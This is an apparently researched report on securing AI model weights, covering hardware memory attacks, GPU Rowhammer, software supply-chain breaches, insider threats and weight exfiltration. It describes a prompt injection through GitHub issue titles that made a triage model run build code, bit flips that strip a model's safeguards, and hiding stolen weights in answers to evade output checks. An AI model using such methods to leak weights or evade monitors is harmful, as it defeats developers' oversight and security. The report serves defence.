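Two earlier attacks worked on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, disclosed on 30 September 2025, also used a passive tap costing under $1,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign false SGX attestations.

The Battering RAM attack used a board that interferes with memory instead of just monitoring it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the board makes several addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets the attacker reach protected data through an address that should lead elsewhere.

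All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption. An older version of SGX for personal computers changed the encryption each time it wrote data, so identical data looked different once encrypted. But that version protected at most 512 MB of memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. Intel has said it can't fix current processors by updating their built-in code. A full repair therefore needs new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* didn't expect soon.

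### What "out of scope" means for weights hosted abroad

In *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement published on the day of the disclosure, Intel confirms its earlier position that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues had also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

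This position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings. Confidential computing can still protect that customer from a remote intruder or an administrator who never touches the servers. Relying on it is a mistake when the owner of the building is the likely attacker.

A developer may want to host weights abroad to give customers faster answers or to meet local rules on data. Encrypted memory and attestation are not enough if it fears that the data-centre operator or the host government will steal the model. Either may have both kinds of access that TEE.fail requires, and a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train is worth far more than a $1,000 tap. The developer would also need to control the building, for example with its own guards and staff, or keep its most valuable weights elsewhere.

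Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a server's location or accepting only processors known to be in secure places. If a key server accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, an attacker could use one tapped machine anywhere in the world to produce a signing key that defeats the check. If it accepts only 1,000 listed processors, the attacker has to tap one of those. This is a large improvement when the listed machines are in trusted hands, but it achieves little if they are all in the building the developer is worried about.

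### Flipping bits without touching the machine

An attacker can also alter a model in memory without opening the server. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Each time the chip opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip regularly refreshes every row to prevent errors, but if a program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Researchers first demonstrated this attack, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago.

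*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. GPU memory responds about four times more slowly than ordinary memory, so a simple program couldn't open rows fast enough, and the attack used many parallel threads instead. The card refreshed its memory every 22 milliseconds, and each bank (a group of rows) needs about 45 nanoseconds between openings, so the program could open rows in a bank about 490,000 times between refreshes. It came close to that limit. It also opened decoy rows to evade a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows.

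The attacker in this study can run programs on the GPU but has no special privileges. The victim might be another customer who takes turns using the same GPU. Someone who can only send prompts to a model doesn't have this access and can't control which memory rows the GPU opens.

The researchers found only eight bit flips in the four banks they tested, or about 16 per gigabyte. A gigabyte holds 500 million 16-bit weights, so there was about one vulnerable bit for every 31 million weights. To change a weight, an attacker first has to find a vulnerable cell in their own memory, then get the system to place the victim's data there.

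### How one bit can ruin a model

The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary values, it represents

*w* = (−1)ˢ · 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ · (1 + *f* / 1024)

where *s* is the sign bit, *e* the exponent and *f* the fraction. The number 0.5 has an exponent of 14, because 2¹⁴⁻¹⁵ = 2⁻¹ = 0.5.

| Bit that flips | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | New value |
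|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 | 01110 | 0000000001 | 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | 1 | 01110 | 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent from 14 to 30, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. If the other weights in the neuron are below 1, this weight will usually dominate the result, and the neuron will pass a huge number to the next layer. The same flip would turn a weight of exactly 1 into infinity.

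Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested five image-recognition networks, including AlexNet and ResNet50. A single bit flip lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. That is nearly all the accuracy such networks normally have, so they would do about as well as random guessing, which is right 0.1% of the time when there are 1,000 categories.

An owner would probably notice a model that gets almost everything wrong, but more selective flips could be harder to spot. Later work by the same group cites PrisonBreak, a method for removing a language model's safeguards with at most 25 targeted bit flips. Causing the flips is harder than finding that a few would be enough, because every target bit must sit in a memory cell that flips in the right direction.

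### From the GPU to the whole computer

Three attacks published in April 2026 target the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. Page tables list where each program's data is in physical memory, and the GPU uses them to stop programs from accessing each other's data.

Suppose an entry directs the attacker's program to page 5, or 0101 in binary. Flipping the first bit changes this to 1101, or page 13. If page 13 contains another part of the attacker's own page table, the program can now edit that table to give itself access to any page, without using Rowhammer again.

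A single uncontrolled bit flip can lead to full read and write access. The attacker could then read another program's weights from the same GPU or change them precisely.

Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, go on to take over the host computer. A GPU can exchange data directly with the computer's main memory, so an altered page table can point there too. The computer's IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that the takeover works only if the IOMMU is off, as it is by default in BIOS settings.

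*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a third attack that takes over the host even with the IOMMU on. The researchers argue that Nvidia's driver, which runs with high privileges on the main processor, trusts the GPU too much. An IOMMU can't prevent harm through memory the driver must share with the GPU. Turning on the IOMMU still stops the other two attacks and is a sensible precaution.

### Getting past error correction

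Nvidia responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two.

A simple code that stores each bit four times has the same strengths and weaknesses. If 0000 becomes 0001, the computer can infer that the original was probably 0000. If it becomes 0011, the computer can detect the error but not correct it. If it becomes 0111, the most likely original is 1111, so the computer wrongly "corrects" it to 1111 without raising an alarm.

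The first four GPU attacks caused too few flips to defeat this defence. The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused thousands of times as many flips as GPUHammer. Earlier attacks opened the decoy rows about as often as the damaging rows. The researchers found that the memory's built-in defence acted only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so they could spend more time on the damaging rows and use decoys mainly when the defence was likely to be monitoring row activity.

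| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Main result | Host takeover with IOMMU on | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Not attempted | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host | Yes | Yes |

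With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct and one triple bit flip that it corrected to the wrong value. The triple flip let the researchers take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

The attacker could also use the detected errors. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs after such an error, and in that time the attacker's program could use the damaged page table to gain control of the host if the IOMMU was off. Even a failed attempt shuts down the GPU until someone resets it. The researchers could cause about one shutdown an hour, which could keep a shared card out of use for several hours a day.

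Researchers tested GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack on Nvidia graphics cards, on four models, but had error correction (ECC) turned on for only one, the A6000. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the attack as working with ECC on all four. Their takeover with ECC on also assumed that nobody else was using the card, so it doesn't demonstrate an attack on another customer sharing it.

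ECC remains worthwhile because it slows the attack. GPUThor took over a computer with an A6000 in about a minute when ECC was off. When it was on, finding suitable flips took about four days, though the final step still took less than two minutes. An administrator could notice an unusual number of corrected errors during those days, but the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so someone has to check it regularly.

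Nvidia issued another security notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, drew on Nvidia's guidance and told its members to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU. It warned that updating the GPU driver wouldn't fully solve the problem and gave priority to shared machines whose users can run their own programs. A company can avoid the risk from other customers by renting a whole GPU, but it still has to control which programs its own staff and suppliers run on it.

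### Which cards are affected

Lin and colleagues caused bit flips on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. These are workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, and cloud companies also rent them out. The A5000 was the most vulnerable, with about 378,000 flips per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware reports that the GeForge team also flipped bits on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, and found weaknesses in most of the 25 GDDR6 cards it tested.

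Neither team managed to flip bits on cards with GDDR6X memory. The GPUThor team also failed on the newer GDDR6 cards it tried and on cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while the GeForge team failed on GDDR7. Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre chips use HBM, so these attacks currently threaten smaller models on workstation cards much more than the largest commercial models.

Those results don't prove that HBM is safe. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory tests in which bits in an older type, HBM2, began to flip after a row was opened about 20,000 times. Those tests used special equipment to control the memory directly, whereas an attacker on a rented GPU would have to open rows as quickly through ordinary programs and get past any built-in defences.

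## How development environments are compromised

Attacking hardware with a probe or a memory tap takes rare skill and physical access to the machine. Developers also store their weights as ordinary files on the networks where they build and test models, and an intruder with a valid access key may be able to reach those networks from anywhere.

### Where models are built

An engineer typically writes code on a laptop and stores it in a shared repository, often on GitHub. When the code changes, an automated build system fetches it, installs the outside packages it needs, runs tests and security scans, and publishes the finished program. The packages come from public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Researchers try out ideas in notebooks, which are documents that combine text with code. The code runs on powerful shared machines. Finished weights go into a model store, which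 may be private storage or a public site such as Hugging Face. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run code, may have access to several of these systems.

The systems in a development environment have to log in to one another. A build system needs a key to publish packages, a notebook needs one to read training data, and a coding agent needs one to propose changes. Engineers often keep these keys in files or in environment variables, which are settings that programs on the machine can read. An intruder who controls one program can therefore copy the keys for several other systems, log in to them, and look for more keys there.

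Zhou and colleagues draw one of their five trust boundaries between a model's provider and its outside suppliers of data, stored models, adapters and software. A package crosses that boundary when a build system installs it, and usually runs with the same permissions as the provider's code.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. Many companies run it inside their build systems, where they also keep access keys.

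Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system in late February 2026 to steal a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. Such a mistake is easy to make. If a project has 40 credentials and its staff have a 97% chance of correctly replacing each one, they have about a 30% chance (0.97⁴⁰) of replacing them all.

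On 19 March, the attackers used a credential that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action, a component that runs the scanner in GitHub's build system. Users choose a version by its tag, a label that anyone with enough control over the repository can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so companies that had deliberately stayed on an old version began running it without changing anything. The normal scan still ran afterwards, so the results looked right.

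The malware collected keys and passwords for cloud services, code repositories, databases, package registries and server clusters, as well as cryptocurrency wallets. It contained the name of a known criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua Security considers it plausible that the group was responsible, because the tools resemble its earlier ones, but notes that someone else could have planted the name.

LiteLLM is a free package that lets programs use more than 100 language models through one interface, so its users often give it keys to several paid accounts. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM executives Dholakia and Jaff explain that the package's build system ran the security scanner Trivy without specifying a version. The scan shared an environment with the release process, where long-lived publishing keys were stored as environment variables. Dholakia and Jaff believe a malicious version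 of Trivy copied those keys.

On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so developers who reviewed it saw nothing suspicious, as Underhill (2026) points out in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems*. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded part of LiteLLM. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing 1.82.8 was enough, because its malware ran whenever Python started.

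A bug in the malware exposed the theft. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware started a new copy of Python, which triggered the malware again, until a developer's machine ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings.

The malicious files were available for these periods:

| Malicious software | Available (UTC) | Duration |
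|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 19 March 17:43 to 20 March 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 program | 19 March 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub | Between 19 March 18:24 and 23 March 01:36 | Up to 79 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, from 10:39 | 40 minutes or 3 hours |

According to Aqua Security's timeline, the team contained the attack at 20:38 on 19 March, but the company's list of affected downloads runs until the next morning. The Docker Hub dates come from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) and cover a second round of malicious releases on 22 March, after the attackers had regained access.

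Reports differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM files were available on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital (2026), the English health service's technology body, puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the upload. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, counted 3.4 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day, which would be about 95,000 in 40 minutes or 424,000 in three hours. Both estimates overstate the number of victims, since many downloads were of older versions and one company's build system may download a package thousands of times. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version before 16:00 to check for the malware, which is the safest advice to follow.

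OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, so these figures need better support.

### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI developers. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. The company confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, and said it had contained the incident and hired outside investigators. TechInformed reported that a Mercor spokesperson declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data.

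The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed a much larger haul of about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also lists a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The article introduces the total as Mercor's own finding but attributes the details to court filings and the hackers. Lapsus$ published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some of Mercor's data, but they can't confirm the total.

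AI developers were more worried about their training methods. A supplier that prepares data for several competitors may know what each one wants its next model to learn and how each one grades answers. Fortune said reports that this information had leaked were unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor, a company spokesman confirmed in an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic declined to comment. The pause shows that Meta took the risk seriously, but it doesn't confirm the leak, because a cautious customer would probably have paused before knowing what the thieves had taken.

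None of these companies has reported losing model weights, and the attackers haven't publicly claimed to have taken any. The malware searched for credentials, not model files, and a company that supplies training data has little need for its customers' weights. The stolen information may still have helped outsiders reach a model. The group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission reportedly learned Anthropic's naming habits from a leak at Mercor.

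### A coding-agent platform with the owner's key

A later LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026) describes another attack, discovered on 11 May, that put malicious code in the official Python package of the French AI developer Mistral AI and in more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM was not affected because its software contacts Mistral's API directly and never loads the Mistral package.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces LiteLLM's October breach, its second, to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published the master key to its coding-agent platform in a public repository. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file from view and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

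An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days later. Staff had given the platform's agents a GitHub token so that the agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code, and the token belonged to the owner of the company's whole account. The attacker copied the token and gained control of every repository. GitHub didn't ask for a second login step, because it had issued the token after the owner completed one.

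The attacker then added build system jobs that collected more secrets, including tokens belonging to two engineers. On other internal systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to commercial inference APIs, which are valuable to the resellers described earlier.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule a few days earlier so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though that would have left more obvious traces.

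The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. PyPI froze it at 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the Docker images by 14:20, after waking the staff who could do so.

The token was stored on the platform that ran the agents, so the attacker didn't need to fool one. A token limited to proposing changes in one repository would have let the agents do their work without giving the attacker control of releases. Someone would still have had to review every proposal, but this would have been much safer than giving an experimental tool the owner's permissions.

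Attackers can also get in by planting instructions in text that an agent reads. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan described such a weakness, "Clinejection", in the project behind Cline, a popular coding agent. Cline's developers used a language model to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and instructions in its title could make the model run code in the build system. Khan showed that an attacker could then reach the keys used to publish Cline. Eight days after he published his findings, someone used a stolen publishing key to release a version of Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

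This is indirect prompt injection with a more valuable target. A model that reads strangers' messages should run in an environment with no publishing keys and no way to alter files used in later releases. It can do its job, labeling reports, without either.

### Pinning, waiting and signing

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Developers can "pin" a package by recording the hash of a version they trust. Their software then rejects any file with a different hash. A version number or tag offers less protection because a publisher, or someone with the publisher's keys, may be able to attach it to different code.

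Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because the image was built from pinned packages. But a company that pins packages must update the hashes to receive security fixes and could pin a malicious version by mistake.

Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, which were available for only hours. But waiting also delays urgent fixes, and it helps only if someone examines the new version in the meantime. The March malware was discovered because a developer had installed it.

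Publishers can also sign their releases with a private key, so users can check where a file came from. The table shows whether each precaution would have protected a user who already had a clean version.

| Precaution | trivy-action, 19 March | LiteLLM, 24 March | LiteLLM, 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin by hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait a week before updating | No, old tags changed | Yes | Yes |
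| Check signatures | Yes, the altered code was unsigned | Yes, if LiteLLM had signed its releases | No, LiteLLM's system signed the malware |

GitHub's "Immutable" badges can be misleading, since they appeared beside the Trivy tags that attackers had altered. Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have locked the tags after moving them, which would have made the malicious versions permanent.

Publishers can isolate a build by running each step in a separate environment, so that a scanner can't read the keys used for publishing. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage if it does. With PyPI's "Trusted Publishing", the registry checks which build job is requesting a token and issues one that expires within minutes.

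LiteLLM began adopting both measures after March, along with signing and pinned build tools. None of them stopped an attacker with the owner's token, who could change the official release process to build and sign the malware. LiteLLM (2026) has since replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, in which the build job proves its identity each time. This removes one key that a thief could copy, but an attacker who controls the build job could still get a valid signature. The approval tied to a device in the office was a better defense against this, provided that no online account could switch it off.

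### Model files that run code

An engineer may also bring in malware by downloading a model. Many older Python models are saved in a format called pickle, which stores a model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call other functions on the computer, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's program before anyone uses the model. The model may still work normally afterward.

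For *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues built a scanner for malicious files and ran it on a copy of Hugging Face's public collection. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, it found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. Some gave an attacker remote control of the machine, while others stole browser passwords or collected system information.

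That is about one malicious model in 7,700. The true share may be higher, because a scanner can miss code that its designers didn't anticipate. A user's risk also depends on which models people download, which a count of files doesn't measure. One malicious copy of a popular model could reach thousands of build systems.

The safetensors format is safer because it stores only the weights and a description of each table of them, with no instructions for the loading program to run. Converting an old pickle file still requires opening it, preferably on an isolated machine without keys or network access. Safetensors also can't prevent a backdoor in the weights, and some models come with separate program files that are as risky as any other downloaded code.

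### Imitation company accounts

Employees may upload models to an attacker's account if it appears to belong to their employer. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes a 2023 exercise in which a security researcher created organisation accounts on Hugging Face under the names of real companies. Employees found the accounts, assumed their employers ran them and asked to join. Some then uploaded private models.

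The researcher owned the accounts and could read and replace everything the employees uploaded. This first step involved no password or software flaw, because the employees uploaded their own weights to the researcher's accounts. The researcher also showed that a model with added malware could give an outsider access to the computers of anyone at the company who loaded it.

A company can reduce this risk by registering its own name, using the site's verification service and telling staff which account is official. Staff should also have an approved place to share models, since a ban alone may lead them to find their own. Signing model files helps protect against replacement, but it can't keep a private model secret after someone has uploaded it to the wrong account.

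### Employees, bribes and planted staff

Employees can steal confidential information using access they already have. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, while building ties with technology companies in China. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a system for training models, but the charges did not concern model weights.

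Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. A system that treats a badge scan as proof of presence would have recorded nothing unusual. Comparing the badge scan with the location of his laptop or logins could have revealed that they didn't match.

Outsiders sometimes try to buy this kind of access. In 2020, a Russian man offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The attempt failed because the employee refused and reported the offer. The FBI arrested the man, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

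Attackers can also get inside a company by being hired. KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who was actually a North Korean worker using a stolen American identity. The worker had passed four video interviews and a background check. The worker's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4 cut it off before the worker reached any company data. KnowBe4 limits what new staff can access, which gave it time to notice.

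Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions makes a single dishonest employee less dangerous, whether that person is a thief, has taken a bribe or got the job under a false name. This works only if the approvals come from two different people. In LiteLLM's October breach, one attacker supplied both. Requiring the second approver to touch a physical key makes that approval safer.

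## Stealing or altering the weights from inside

An intruder who gets into a developer's network through a malicious package or a dishonest employee usually still has to find the weights, get permission to read them, decrypt them and move a very large file out of the network before anyone stops the transfer. Altering the model can be easier, because some methods don't require access to the network.

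### From a foothold to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, points out that people often use weights but seldom need to read them freely. An engineer testing a model needs only its answers, so an AI company can provide a simple program that runs the model and returns text but can't copy the weights. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights.

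Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip needs them decrypted to calculate with them. A server that answers queries therefore holds readable weights in memory while it runs, and an intruder who controls the server can read them without breaking the encryption. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this, though someone with physical access can defeat current versions.

RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way to bypass the main defences. It also knew of at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. Meta's first LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after Meta had sent the weights to approved researchers. A Mistral model leaked in 2024, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak seems to have involved breaking into the developer's network.

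### Moving two terabytes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it out takes 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

The large size of the weights doesn't prevent theft if nobody monitors the connection. The group that extorted Mercor claimed to have taken twice that much data. But a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that a theft takes long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic announced "preliminary" controls of this kind in May 2025.

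The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' answers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, imagine a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of the whole trillion-parameter model. A cap on the service's total traffic that allowed for these answers would also let a thief send out the whole model in 16 hours. If the service ran on 1,000 servers with a separate cap on each, a thief who controlled one server would need almost two years, though one who controlled all of them would still need only 16 hours.

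The developer can also check that outgoing data looks like ordinary answers. A thief would then have to hide the weights inside real answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through fake customer accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this would take as

*T* = *M* · *c* / (*E* · *N* · *s*)

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the bits each user receives per day, *N* the number of fake accounts and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, they assume up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of up to 10%. At those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

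| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A developer could make theft much slower by generating images, voice and video on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model send out only text.

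The researchers also assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day. On that assumption, a thief hiding compressed weights in text would succeed 83% of the time. If the daily chance were 1%, the thief would succeed 15% of the time. Nobody knows the true figure, so their estimates are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting thefts.

### Shrinking the weights

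Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to still work quickly. A thief can compress a model much more heavily, because they can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

Brown and colleagues divide the weights into small groups and replace each group with a number that identifies the closest match in a list of typical groups. For example, eight 16-bit weights take up 128 bits. If the list has 256 entries, the number needs only 8 bits, or one bit per weight. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the approximate weights and trains them on ordinary text.

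The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They describe this as 16-fold compression, but by those figures it is about 14-fold. After repair, the compressed copy scored 54.9% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The copy was also worse at predicting ordinary text, giving the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

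The 32-fold compression in the table goes further than this experiment supports. It would leave half a bit per weight, and at 0.58 bits the small model's score had already fallen to 48.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model lost more under milder compression, dropping from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might survive 160-fold compression, because its compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but they didn't test whether the compressed model still worked.

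The team also tried three defences. Training a model to be harder to compress increased the size of the compressed file by only 3% to 10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, failed because standard algebra can undo much of the rearrangement. A watermark in the weights that recorded where and when a copy was made worked better. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived ordinary fine-tuning. It can help trace a theft but not prevent one, and the researchers didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

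### Checking and shrinking the answers

A compromised server can hide data in its answers through its choice of words. The toy model from earlier gives "tea" a probability of 0.67 and "milk" 0.24, so the server could send "tea" to mean 0 and "milk" to mean 1, and either word would look natural to a reader. A developer can make this harder by recalculating the answers.

But serving software chooses each token using a random number, which it generates from a starting value called a seed. Suppose that numbers from 0 to 0.67 select "tea" and those from 0.67 to 0.91 select "milk". If the seed produces 0.50, an uncompromised server must output "tea". If a compromised server outputs "milk" instead, an isolated second server can detect the change by repeating the calculation with the same seed. Rounding differences between machines matter only when the random number is very close to a boundary, so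 the thief can hide data only in those rare cases.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, using open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, they cut the amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible. They estimate that leaking a 1-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The second server can check a finished answer faster than the first can write one, because it processes all the tokens together. The method assumes that the thief hasn't also compromised the second server, and it doesn't protect a backup that the thief can reach another way.

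The developer can also shrink the answers and lower the upload limit to match. The powerful model would send a short version of each answer, and a small model outside would expand it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, reduced answers to about 3% of their original size by having a model rewrite them concisely and then compressing the result. In the example above, the service's traffic would fall from 3 terabytes a day to 90 gigabytes, and a thief would need 22 days instead of 16 hours to leak the 2-terabyte model. If the thief compressed the weights 14-fold, the leak would take 1.6 days.

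The paper's title refers to a more extreme method, in which a weak model sends a strong one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer. This corrected 23.3% of the weak model's mistakes on school mathematics problems that stronger models could solve. But the weak model corrected 19.1% when it answered the questions itself, so most of the improvement came from revising the answer. On the harder AIME contest problems, it did better without the strong model's help (10.8%) than with it (6.9%). Brief rewriting is therefore a more convincing basis for a lower limit.

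### RAND's five security levels

Upload limits address only part of the problem. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Earlier sections cover several of these, including side channels, malicious packages, bribery and distillation.

The report also defines five classes of attacker by their resources and skills, with a security level (SL) to match each one.

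| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
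| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The standard described below |

RAND based the levels on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, who rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. The experts largely agreed about less capable attackers and disagreed much more about states. Eight of the 38 attacks looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the stronger two. RAND warns that these ratings may be too low for states, because most of their operations never become public.

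A level is therefore an informed judgement about which attackers a system could stop, and a company can't prove it has reached one by completing a checklist. The levels cover only theft, and RAND deliberately left out poisoned training data and other attacks that change a model.

### The Security Level 5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. The preliminary draft comes from a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from AI developers and former government officials. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

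The weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a group of machines inside a single building. It is part of a larger network with no internet connection. Only approved and signed programs can run in the enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave, even if an intruder controls all the software. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, with appropriate guards.

Suppose a company wants the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take at least a year. It could cap outgoing data at about 5.5 gigabytes a day, or 390 megabytes if it assumes a thief can compress the weights 14-fold. The lower cap still allows about 65 million words a day, which is plenty for a research team reading the model's reports. It is about 1/8,000 of the traffic in the public service that Brown and colleagues imagine.

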